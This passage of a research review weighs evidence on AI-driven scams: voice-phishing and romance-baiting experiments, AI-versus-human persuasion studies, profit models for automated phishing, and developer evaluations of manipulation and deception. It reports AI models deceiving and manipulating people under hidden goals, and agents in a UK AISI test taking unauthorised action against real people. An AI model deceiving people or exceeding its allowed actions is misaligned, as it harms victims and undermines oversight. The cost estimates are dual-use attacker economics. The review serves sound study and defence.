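The researchers ran the four groups one after another and did not assign volunteers to them at random, so differences between the volunteers may explain part of the decline. But the drop from 77% to 33% is far too large to be due to chance.

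The phone number results show a weakness of role-play. A general warning made almost no difference to how many people gave out the chief executive's number, but disclosures fell from 17 to 8 when the researchers listed direct phone numbers among the examples of sensitive information. Many of the participants who gave it out earlier probably hadn't realised it was secret. Real secretaries know their employer's rules better and have more to lose than someone playing the role for fifteen minutes.

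ViKing's improvisation both helped and hurt it. When volunteers asked for its full name and email address, it invented plausible ones. When one volunteer asked whether it knew the chief executive's name, it invented a name, and the volunteer ended the call. It also tended to interrupt people who were spelling something out, and attempts to get a password failed more often when it did. ViKing's language model dates from late 2023, so a newer system would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

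Longer calls succeeded slightly less often. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation gives people more chances to notice the deception. However, ViKing ended the call once it had the information it asked for, so success may have shortened the calls.

The experiment measured how often ViKing succeeded but had no human callers, so it does not show whether a person using the same false identities would have obtained the information from more volunteers or fewer. Success rates from other telephone studies cannot serve as a human baseline, because their callers made different requests of different people.

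### AI and human voices reading the same scam

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human voices, using recordings. Three of its researchers also worked on the 101-volunteer email experiment. The team randomly assigned each of 4,100 US adults to one of 37 conditions. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, and rated the caller on five-point scales. The team tested six AI voice models and five scams: two about a card or email account, one asking for a donation, one involving the police and a grandmother, and one in which a cloned voice played a sister in distress.

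Across all the scams, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The rate was highest, at 36%, for the scam involving a sister in distress. Because both figures include people who were unsure, the share who said yes may be much lower. Participants were also judging a call made to someone else. The caller could not respond to their doubts, the sister was not theirs, and they had no money at stake.

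The 36% may reflect the emotional pull of the story about the sister as well as the cloned voice, since that story differed from the others in both. A human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%, almost as high. The team compared five AI models with a human voice in three scams, apparently the three with an unknown caller, so it seems that no human voice was tested in the sister story.

Comparisons within one scam are more informative. Heiding and colleagues report that the best AI voices were rated about the same as human voices, and sometimes slightly higher. The results for the donation scam look less favourable to AI. The published odds ratios imply that about 24% of people would or might comply across all versions of that scam, compared with 32.6% for the human voice. This rough calculation assumes that the odds ratios are not adjusted for other factors, and the average could include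 a model that did as well as the human.

The groups were also too small to show whether AI and human voices succeed equally often. With 4,100 people in 37 conditions, a typical group had about 110. If the true rate were 16.5% for both voices, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 10 percentage points either way, so a finding that the two are "on par" is compatible with AI being considerably better or worse.

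Participants' ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than their ratings of how human the caller sounded. The team concludes that a good story matters more than a perfect voice, which may be true. But someone who is inclined to comply will also tend to describe the caller as persuasive, so persuasiveness and compliance partly measure the same thing.

### Can people tell that a caller is AI?

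Listeners in several experiments could not reliably tell AI voices from human ones. In the voice study by Heiding's team, participants correctly identified AI voices 70% of the time, but human voices only 24 to 46% of the time. They seem to have suspected most callers of being AI, whether or not they were.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam recordings to 22 Americans. Two AI voices and two men read the same four scripts, once calmly and once urgently. Listeners identified 37.5% of the recordings correctly. For six of the eight AI recordings, the most common answer was "human". Listeners also tended to mistake the human recordings for AI.

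The paper describes 37.5% as worse than chance, but its 50% benchmark assumes two possible answers. Listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone choosing at random among three answers would be right a third of the time. A separate analysis compared how often listeners labelled AI and human recordings as AI, and found that they could barely tell the two apart. That conclusion is better supported than the claim that listeners tended to get it wrong.

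Many listeners treated pauses and filler words as signs of a human. The researchers had written these into the scripts for all the speakers, so they could not show which speakers were human. They may even have made the human speakers seem less human, since people reading out a written "um" can sound unnatural. With only two speakers of each kind, the result could also reflect those particular voices.

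Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes an experiment in which warnings made listeners less likely to mistake Scottish-sounding AI voices for real people, but no better at telling AI from human speech. Warnings may therefore just make people more suspicious.

Recognising AI does not always protect people. After the researchers told ViKing's volunteers that the callers had been AI, 82% said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Yet 52% gave away the confidential information, so at least a third of the volunteers both gave it away and said they had recognised the AI. Some may have recognised it only in hindsight. Others may have thought it normal for a company to use an automated caller, as companies increasingly do, so an attacker who poses as a bank's automated service does not need to sound human.

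### Voices and faces the victim knows

A cloned voice could help an attacker most when the victim knows the person being imitated. The study of 4,100 participants assigned recordings at random and did not match participants with voices they knew, so it did not test the effect of familiarity.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested voice cloning with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice that appeared to come from that person's number. The combination was highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work particularly well in a supposed family emergency. But seven pairs are too few to estimate how often such calls succeed. The study also cannot separate the effect of the cloned voice from that of the false number, and a false caller ID alone had a significant effect in the experiment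 by Tu and colleagues.

To measure what cloning adds, researchers would have to compare it with how criminals already run these frauds. Switzerland's national cyber security centre, the NCSC, regularly receives reports of "shock calls", in which the caller poses as a police officer, claims that a son or daughter has been in a serious accident, and briefly puts on someone who asks for help in a distressed voice. A frightened parent may not notice that those few words come from a stranger. If so, a clone would add less to a shock call than to a calm ten-minute conversation.

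Scammers have also used a deepfake of a company's boss in a video conference to reinforce a demand for money, according to the NCSC, which describes such cases as rare but likely to become more common. For *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people about scams involving AI-generated media. Most had relied on familiar voices and the social situation instead of checking who was really contacting them. Such accounts help explain why the frauds work, but we can't tell from them how often similar attempts fail, or whether an ordinary phone call from someone posing as the boss would have been enough.

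### Seven days of messages

The only experiment here that compares AI with humans in a scam-like conversation took place entirely by text. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted with two partners for seven days, without knowing that one was AI. The AI imitated human texting habits, including delays and small typing errors. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

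Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended. They also reported more trust in the AI partner. Each volunteer had both kinds of partner, so the gap cannot come from assigning more trusting people to the AI.

The difference could still be due to chance, because the percentages correspond to only about ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. How often chance would produce a gap this large depends on how many volunteers installed both apps. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, it would happen about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would happen about 18% of the time. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew before the end, for reasons the researchers describe as unrelated to the study.

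The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app and gave a different reason for installing it. Some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The researchers could have ruled this out by deciding at random which partner recommended which app.

The human partners were beginners with six hours of training over two days, and they took part as part of their ordinary work. Workers in real scam compounds have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence. Gressel and colleagues therefore consider their human result a conservative estimate of what a criminal group could achieve. An experienced scammer might have narrowed or closed the gap.

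The AI may have succeeded partly because it gave volunteers more attention. Volunteers sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI partner, which was designed to restart the conversation after a long silence, and several praised it as a good listener. A gang could also give victims more attention by assigning fewer to each worker, so the AI's advantage might have been smaller against a human with unlimited time.

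Interviews from the same project suggest another comparison, between AI agents and workers who use AI. All 34 insiders whom the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to polish or translate messages or draft replies. In these gangs, an AI agent would replace someone who already has AI's help, so its added effect could be much smaller than the difference between AI and an unaided person.

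The experiment covers only part of the fraud. Insiders said that junior workers build trust and then hand victims to senior specialists, who extract the money. Installing an app on a friend's recommendation shows some trust, but much less than transferring savings does. The volunteers had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas many real targets stop replying after the first message.

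When the researchers revealed that one partner was AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. During the week, some had briefly doubted that this partner was human, but nearly all of them had decided that it was. Gressel and colleagues attribute the later accuracy to hindsight, which may also have inflated the share of ViKing's volunteers (82%) who said they had recognised AI.

### AI against expert persuaders

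Experiments that did not involve fraud provide much stronger evidence that AI can out-persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 19,000 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, an AI or a human tried to change a participant's view on a British policy question. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. The table gives the average change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

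| Human persuaders | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

This comparison avoids several weaknesses of the romance-baiting experiment. The human persuaders included world debating champions, often prepared for hours, and could win up to £1,000. The samples were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain any of the leads.

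In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Getting people to give money is closer to what a fraudster wants, but the charity was real and nobody could lose more than £1, so a suspicious person had little reason to refuse.

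The most useful result for telephone attacks is that the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. The estimated difference was then zero, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 points either way. Without those limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and accurate claims were no more effective than inaccurate ones.

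A phone call imposes a similar limit. At a typical speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply would take two minutes, and few people would listen to a stranger for that long. One of ViKing's volunteers found it "too wordy", even though its replies averaged 15 seconds or less in half of its calls. Human callers would be faster than the debaters in the experiment, because people speak several times faster than those debaters typed. AI's advantage in typed conversation may therefore shrink or vanish on the phone.

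The slowed AI did as well as coached elite debaters, who changed people's views about twice as much as random laypeople did. That comparison is approximate because it spans separate experiments. If the same held for scam calls, even a slowed AI would still help criminals who are not unusually persuasive.

Fraud also requires an attacker to make a false identity believable. These experiments did not test that, and facts about a policy do not help with it. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, which kept AI text out of the human conversations but also prevented people from using prepared answers. Workers in scam compounds told Gressel's team that they copied from ready-made scripts, so a criminal's human operators may be faster than the debaters, even if they are less skilled.

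AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. Fading would matter little to an attacker who needs Ruth to change a bank account during the conversation. It could matter more in a romance scam, where the victim has to keep trusting the scammer for months, although repeated contact might sustain the effect.

### A trial with live calls

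A direct test would randomly assign people to receive a live call from an AI or a human. Both callers would need the same false identity, the same facts about the person and the same freedom to answer questions. ViKing covers only AI calls, and the 4,100-person study includes both kinds of voice but no live conversation.

Such a trial looks practical, since Tu and colleagues made recorded scam calls to 3,000 university numbers without warning the recipients. If about half the targets complied, each arm would need roughly 520 people for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. The human arm would also need several callers, because with only one the result would depend heavily on that person's skill, as it did in Braunschweig, where a single researcher wrote all the human spear phishing emails.

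A third arm, in which a human caller reads replies that AI suggests, would help separate the effect of the words from that of the voice. If that arm did as well as unassisted human callers and the AI caller did worse, the AI's voice or timing would be the cause. If both arms that used AI's words did equally badly, the words would be the more likely cause.

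## How much of the added effect comes from lower cost?

Most of AI's advantage over a skilled human phisher comes from lower cost. In both of the main email experiments, AI got no more clicks per target than the human writers, but it needed almost no labour for each email. How much this saving helps an attacker depends on wages, the money each victim yields, and work that the published estimates leave out. Insiders say that forced workers are still cheaper than AI for romance scams that take months of conversation.

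### Time and cost per email

In Czybik and colleagues' Braunschweig study, a human writer took 11 hours and 40 minutes to produce 100 emails. The team had fixed this pace in advance, so it does not show how fast an expert could work. The AI produced 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on one graphics processor, at a cost of about $120, or about three cents per email. Searches cost $20 and computing cost $100, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour.

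The cost per click also depends on what the writer's time is worth. The table uses two hourly wages from the email study by Heiding's team: the US average of $34.55 and an estimated global average of $2.25.

| | Human writer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 100 | 3,310 |
| Cost at the US wage | 11.67 hours × $34.55 = $403 | 3,310 × $0.03 = $99 |
| Cost at the global wage | 11.67 hours × $2.25 = $26 | $99 |
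| Clicks | 24 | 330 |
| Cost per click, US wage | $16.80 | $0.30 |
| Cost per click, global wage | $1.09 | $0.30 |

Clicks on the AI's emails were 56 times cheaper at the US wage but less than four times cheaper at the global wage. Both figures assume that nobody spends time on the AI's emails. One minute of human attention per email would raise the AI's cost per click to about $6 at the US wage and 68 cents at the global wage.

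Clicks that cost more can still bring in more total profit. If the human writer had emailed all 4,010 people and kept the same click rate, the emails would have drawn about 560 more clicks than the AI's. At the global wage, each extra click would have cost about $1.66. An attacker who expected to earn more than that per click would profit more by hiring the writer, unless they had plenty of other people to attack.

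In the email study by Heiding and colleagues, researching and writing to one person by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI tool cost about four cents per email. The study gives no click rate for these handmade emails. The experts also sent a single text to 24 people, which got 13 clicks. If that text took half an hour to write, each click cost about $1.35 at the US wage and 10 cents at the global wage, compared with 9 cents for the AI without any labour. A human paid the global wage can therefore be almost as cheap as AI when one message suits a whole group.

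### The profit model

Heiding and colleagues estimate an attacker's profit from each email as:

profit = m × p × q − (w × t + C)

| Term | Meaning | Value for AI emails |
|---|---|---|
| m | Payoff from a successful attack | $136 |
| p | Probability that the recipient clicks | 53.8% |
| q | Probability that a click yields money | 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% |
| w | Hourly wage the attacker gives up | $34.55 or $2.25 |
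| t | Attacker's time per email | 1 minute |
| C | Fixed cost per email | 5 cents |

The fixed cost is four cents for AI plus one cent for the internet domain used to send the email. The paper prints a minus sign before C, but C is a cost in its results, as it is here.

With the middle value of q, the expected revenue per email is $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 = $1.72, or $1.67 after the fixed cost. Sixty emails an hour bring in about $100. Subtracting the US wage the attacker could earn in an ordinary job leaves a profit of $66 an hour.

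| Profit per hour | q = 0.6% | q = 2.35% | q = 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, US wage | −$33.70 | −$31.10 | −$22.90 |
| AI alone, US wage | −$11.20 | $65.70 | $309.60 |
| Human expert, global wage | −$1.40 | $1.20 | $9.40 |
| AI alone, global wage | $21.10 | $98.00 | $341.90 |

AI with human corrections was less profitable than AI alone in every case, because checking and correcting took more than four minutes per email and hardly changed the click rate.

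### How far to trust the profits

The least certain input is q, for which Heiding and colleagues used conversion rates from legitimate marketing. The low value is the rate for real estate, the high value is the rate for food and drink, and the middle value is the median across industries. People who have clicked on a phishing link may be easier to deceive again, or they may notice the fraud before they lose anything.

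At the US wage, AI breaks even when q is about 0.9%, while the human expert breaks even at 23%. At the global wage, the thresholds are 0.1% and 1.5%. The model therefore supports the claim that AI is profitable under more conditions than the human expert, but it gives weaker support for any particular profit figure.

The $136 payoff is an industry average, and Heiding and colleagues suggest a range from $10 to more than $10,000. The payoff affects whether cost or persuasion matters more. At $136 and the middle q, an extra percentage point on the click rate is worth only three cents per target, while AI saves about $17 per target at the US wage. No human could be persuasive enough to make up for that. At $10,000, a point is worth $2.35, so a human would make up the extra cost with a click rate seven points above the AI's. At the global wage, a lead of half a point would be enough. A fraudster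 after one of Ruth Keller's larger invoices might therefore care more about success than cost.

The profit model also overstates the time needed for the methods without AI. It counts 30 minutes per recipient for the expert email and 15 for the spam, although everyone in each group received the same text. An earlier cost analysis, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), also used 15 minutes, as the time needed to find or write the text of a generic email. A spammer has to do that only once for all recipients. If the same spam went to just 100 people, it would earn about $109 an hour at the US wage and the middle q, compared with $66 for the AI.

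Using the click rates from Braunschweig also changes the results. At the global wage and the middle q, phishing would earn about $14 an hour with AI and about $4 with a human writer who spends seven minutes per email. That is a ratio of about three, compared with more than 80 in the table above. When the human's profit is close to zero, a small change in the assumptions can make the ratio enormous or meaningless. The same problem weakens Heiding and colleagues' widely quoted claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

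### How many targets pay for the system?

Heiding and colleagues allow 260 hours for building an AI phishing system, which comes to $16,120 at $62 an hour, the average for a machine learning engineer. The first column of results below gives their break-even points, the number of targets at which profits cover this cost. The other two columns each change one input.

| q | Published estimate (global wage, 54% click rate) | US wage | 10% click rate, as in Braunschweig |
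|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 3,100 | about 16,400 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 14,700 | about 69,700 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | never | never |

Even 70,000 targets may be few for a criminal group that can reuse the system in many campaigns. The estimated cost of building the system may also be too high, since it is based on a US engineer's wage for the developer but only $2.25 an hour for the attacker. Someone who built the system at the attacker's wage would spend $585 and break even after about 360 targets at the middle q.

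These figures compare AI phishing with an ordinary job, not with phishing by hand. Heiding and colleagues write that AI overtakes the human expert at around 5,000 targets. Their inputs instead imply about 15,500 targets at the global wage, because AI then saves only about $1.04 per target. At the US wage, they imply about 970.

### Do AI prices still matter?

For single emails, the price of AI has little effect on profit. Each email takes a minute of human attention, which costs 58 cents at the US wage, while the AI costs 4 cents. If the AI were free, profit would rise from $66 to $68 an hour. If it cost ten times as much, profit would fall to $44 an hour.

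The four-cent figure is based on 2024 models. The newest prices in the paper, which appeared in February 2026, are from 2025. They come to $1.25 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $10 per million written for GPT-5, and $5 and $25 for Claude Opus. If researching a target and writing the email took 20,000 tokens of reading and 1,000 of writing, it would cost 3.5 cents with GPT-5 and 12.5 cents with Claude Opus. Developers have since released stronger models, but their prices would have to be many times higher to make AI emails unprofitable at the middle q.

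### Phone calls

Calls cost more than emails because the system has to listen and speak for minutes at a time. In an experiment with 240 volunteers playing secretaries, Figueiredo and colleagues paid an average of 39 cents per call. Dividing by the success rate gives 50 cents to $1.16 per successful call, depending on how strongly the volunteers had been warned. A real attacker would pay more per success, since many people would not answer or hang up at once.

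In the voice study with 4,100 participants, Heiding and colleagues estimate that human callers would lose about $27 an hour at US wages. Three of the six AI voice systems would make $1 to $3 an hour, and the other three would lose money. They conclude that the main risk of AI calls at present comes from cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. But the estimates rely on what people said they would do after hearing a recording, and the profits are small enough that slightly lower compliance could turn them into losses.

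Heiding wrote in an online comment that a human caller in the Philippines earning $2 an hour would be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expects this to change in the coming years. The study's figures fit that view. If its US wage was also $34.55, a human caller would bring in about $7.50 an hour before wages, or about $5.50 after a $2 wage.

However, an AI system can make many calls at once, unlike a person. At $1 to $3 an hour, a single line would need 226 to 655 days of continuous calling to recover the same $16,120 development cost. A hundred lines running at once would take two to seven days, if there were enough people to call.

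### Why scam compounds still use people

The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI in late 2024 and 2025 named cost as the main barrier to automating romance-baiting, because trafficked workers were cheaper than AI services. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust with them, largely through scripted text conversations. Many of these workers receive little or no pay, so automating their jobs would save less in wages than it normally would.

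Greenberg (2026) reports in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* that gangs sometimes profit from the workers themselves by demanding ransoms for trafficking victims at the end of their captivity in the compounds. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that the gangs may not yet feel forced to automate.

Long conversations also use far more tokens than an email does, because the system rereads part of the history before each reply. Suppose it runs 30 conversations and sends 100 replies a day in each, reading 5,000 tokens and writing 50 per reply. At the 2025 prices, this would cost about $20 a day with GPT-5 and $79 with Claude Opus. Eight hours of work at the global average wage cost $18. Under this hypothetical workload, AI would not save money compared with a low-paid or unpaid worker.

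The insiders' claim is still weaker evidence than financial accounts would be. Gangs also pay for buildings, food, guards and protection by local authorities, and the insiders may have compared AI only with the cost of one more worker in an existing compound. Police raids add to these costs. Erin West, a former prosecutor who leads an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that an automated operation could fit into a two-bedroom apartment. Gangs may therefore automate to avoid the police even before AI becomes cheaper than forced labour.

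### What limits attackers once messages are almost free

Attackers still have to get their messages past spam filters, which Heiding and colleagues say typically flag a domain after about 100 emails. The one cent per email in their profit model covers new domains, so the expense is small, but each new domain gives defenders another chance to spot the campaign. In Braunschweig, the wording of the emails gave filters little to detect. Czybik and colleagues note that the repeated sender names could still have exposed their emails, so personalised text does not hide a campaign that reuses identities.

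Accounts can cost much more than the messages sent from them. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often set up social media and dating profiles with purchased identities at $70 to $100 each. For $70, an attacker could produce more than 2,000 emails at Braunschweig's costs. Closing a fake account may therefore cost the scammer more than blocking a few messages.

The profit model also leaves out the work of getting the money after an attack succeeds. At the middle q, an hour of AI phishing yields about 0.76 successful attacks. If each took a person one hour to turn into cash, the profit at the US wage would fall from $66 to about $22 per hour worked. The human expert's result would barely change, because so few of the expert's attacks succeed each hour. In romance-baiting, insiders considered the senior specialists' work too important to leave to AI. If AI brought these specialists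 more victims than they could handle, the extra victims would add little revenue.

Defenders can also use AI. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a language model costs $3 to $9. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 AI emails from the experiment and none of 18 legitimate ones. But with so few legitimate emails, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 18%, which would make the filter unusable.

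Low costs also help keep attacks profitable despite better filters and warnings to potential victims. At the global wage and the middle q, a filter that stopped about a third of emails would eliminate the human expert's profit, while AI would remain profitable until the filter stopped about 95%. In Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment, the strongest warning more than doubled the cost of a successful call, but only to $1.16, which would deter few attackers if a typical victim were worth $136.

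## Can simulated victims and AI judges replace human participants?

When AI developers and government evaluators test a model's ability to deceive people before its release, they usually don't send anyone a deceptive message. Often another model plays the victim, or judges grade what the tested model writes. These tests can compare models under identical conditions, but nobody seems to have shown that the scores predict how often people fall for an impersonation attack.

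Evaluators have several reasons to avoid contacting people. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, describes simulation as fast, cheap and standardised, though less exact than a well-designed study with human participants. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* cites ethical concerns about testing personalised attacks on their targets. Evaluators may also lose control of an agent that can reach the public. During a hacking test by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

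| Method | What goes in | What evaluators score | What would show that the score predicts human behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated victim | An attacking model and a model playing an invented person | Whether the simulated person complies | People comply with the same attacks at similar rates |
| Grading | Messages and a list of criteria | How well each message meets the criteria | Messages with higher grades get more clicks |
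| Paid participants | A model with a hidden goal, and volunteers | Changes in views, choices or spending | The model has a similar effect on people outside a study |
| Requests for criminal help | Questions a fraudster might ask | How much the answers would help | Fraudsters who get these answers deceive more people |
| Randomised attackers | People working with or without AI | Tasks they complete | The same people gain as much against real targets |

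### Models that play the victim

In Meta's spear phishing test, a model invents a victim with a job, interests, a location and a cultural background. A model then plays that person while the model under test tries to build rapport and persuade them to do something unsafe, such as installing malware. Each attacking model faced 250 such cases. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3 70B succeeded in 24% of its attempts and the larger Llama 3 405B in 14%.

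Llama 3 70B also played the victim and judged whether each attack had worked. If both rates come from 250 attempts, the gap is too large to be explained by chance, but it doesn't show that the smaller model would deceive more people. A model may respond more readily to messages that resemble its own, or judge them more generously. Repeating the test with a different victim and judge would show how much this affected the results.

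Wan and colleagues compared their AI judge with four human evaluators, who rated all five models on the same ten cases without knowing which model was which. The AI and human scores were strongly correlated, at 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If that figure is based on the five models' average scores, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be much weaker.

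The human evaluators were also grading conversations between two AI models. They gave GPT-4 Turbo an average persuasion score of 2.90 out of 5 and Llama 3 405B 2.62, but nobody knows how many extra victims, if any, a 0.28-point difference would mean.

In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays a person who has just received $100 and should use it rationally. Evaluators can count the resulting payments. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports results from 1,000 conversations per comparison. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of its conversations, more than any other model, partly by asking for small sums. OpenAI's deep research system obtained the most money, 21% of the total available.

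The best model therefore depends on the measure. In 100 conversations, deep research would collect about $2,100. If 57 of 100 simulated victims paid $3 each, the con artist would collect $171. A fraudster would probably prefer the larger total, although small payments can matter if they lead to larger ones.

With 1,000 conversations, the margin of error on the 57% is about 3 percentage points either way. That margin covers chance variation in how GPT-4o plays the victim. It doesn't cover the difference between GPT-4o and a person, who has bills to pay and may remember being cheated, and that difference could be far larger. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real-world risk also depends on how attackers personalise, distribute and repeat their messages. Others still use the test, and UK AISI's *Make Me Pay* lets evaluators run it on other developers' models.

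### Grading messages against a list of criteria

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* used panels of three models to grade 17,916 AI-written emails. The models gave yes-or-no answers on eight qualities, including personalisation, persuasiveness and sender credibility. They were shown the social media posts each email was based on, so they could check whether its details were real.

On a sample of 150 emails, the panels agreed with two human annotators on 97.75% of 1,200 answers. High agreement was easy to reach because the emails had most of the qualities the panels checked for. About 90% of the panels' answers were "yes", averaged across the five models that wrote the emails. If the sample was similar, a judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with the humans about 90% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about the sender's credibility, which seems to matter a great deal to recipients.

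High agreement shows that models can apply the criteria much as trained people do, but not that the criteria predict clicks. The panels rated at least 96% of the emails from four of the five models as persuasive, so this grade could hardly distinguish better emails from worse ones. In Braunschweig, only about 10% of people clicked on AI spear phishing.

Heiding's experiment with 101 volunteers gives another reason for doubt. Personalisation made more people trust the AI's emails than the experts' shared message, but both had a 54% click rate. A grader who rewarded personalisation would have wrongly predicted more clicks for the AI's emails.

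Asking ordinary people for ratings doesn't solve the problem. In the user study for *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, participants gave the AI phishing emails a lower average suspicion score (2.75 out of 5) than genuine business emails (3.11). People asked to look for signs of deception may find them even in messages they would answer without hesitation at work.

### Paid participants and a model with a hidden goal

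Google DeepMind also tests its models on people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Many chatted with Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, without knowing that the model had instructions to steer them towards one option.

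In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The remaining participants read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus. The petition and the charity were invented, as the researchers later explained. The table shows the results for public policy.

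| | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replies containing a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Participants who changed sides, of those who first disagreed | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Participants willing to sign the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Participants willing to donate | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% |

The model that had been told to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often, with little or no extra effect. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. That may be because they put people off, or because the model used them when someone was already resisting. Either way, evaluators can't measure a model's influence on people by counting its manipulative cues.

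Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the same pattern between two generations of models. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a study with 610 participants found no significant difference in how much the models influenced people. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's danger threshold for manipulation. The study could have missed a modest difference, because even if 421 people had talked to each model and about half had been persuaded, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 7 percentage points either way.

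Results also varied by topic. When the model had only the hidden goal, 62% of participants who had preferred the other investment changed their minds, compared with 35% of those who read cards. For health supplements, the figures were 41% with the model and 46% with cards. A single persuasion score would hide this difference, and neither result shows how well the model would impersonate a roofing firm.

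These studies measure human behaviour directly, which is a great advantage over simulation. But the participants knew they were using a chatbot, and the model did not claim to be anyone they trusted. The comparison with cards also can't show whether a human fraudster would have done better, unlike the persuasion experiments in which AI competed with people.

### Do simulated people respond like real ones?

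Akbulut and colleagues also provide the closest available comparison between simulated and real participants. They generated conversations about policy in which another model played a user with high or low expertise and high or low resistance to the AI's suggestions. A judge model then checked the AI's replies for manipulative cues.

| AI's instructions | Replies with a cue, simulated users | Replies with a cue, real users |
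|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative cues | 64.5% | 30.3% |
| Pursue the hidden goal only | 22.3% | 8.8% |

The simulation ranked the two versions correctly, but both rates were more than twice those with real users. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated users interact differently from real ones. The comparison covered how the AI behaved towards users, so it doesn't show whether simulated people give in as often as real people do. No published study seems to have compared how people and simulated victims respond to the same impersonation messages.

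Researchers could first test simulated victims on messages whose click rates are already known, such as the ten emails in the hospital trial by Ho and colleagues. They could have a model play members of the hospital's staff and check whether it ranked the emails in the same order as the staff's actual click rates. With only ten emails, a rank correlation below about 0.65 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The test would also need a model that had not been trained on the published results.

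The Braunschweig emails would be a harder test, because simulated victims would have to reproduce the human writer's 14-point lead over the AI. A model that responds more readily to AI-written text might wrongly put the AI ahead.

Ranking emails correctly would still not be enough to estimate how much more often people click on one than another. Suppose real click rates are 10% for one email and 15% for another, and simulated victims click twice as often on both. The ranking would be correct, but the simulated gap would be 10 percentage points instead of 5.

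### What evaluators now report

Developers disagree about whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion. OpenAI's later *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under a revised safety framework, lists only biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as tracked categories.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still covers harmful manipulation. A month earlier, Google DeepMind (2026) had called its threshold for this risk exploratory.

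In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a test of influence campaigns. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, describes how the model runs a campaign on a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents. In one scenario, the model tries to discourage people from voting. This tests whether an agent can sustain a long operation despite obstacles, which an agent that researches a target and then impersonates someone would also need to do. But no real person sees the posts, and the campaign aims to influence a crowd rather than gain one person's trust.

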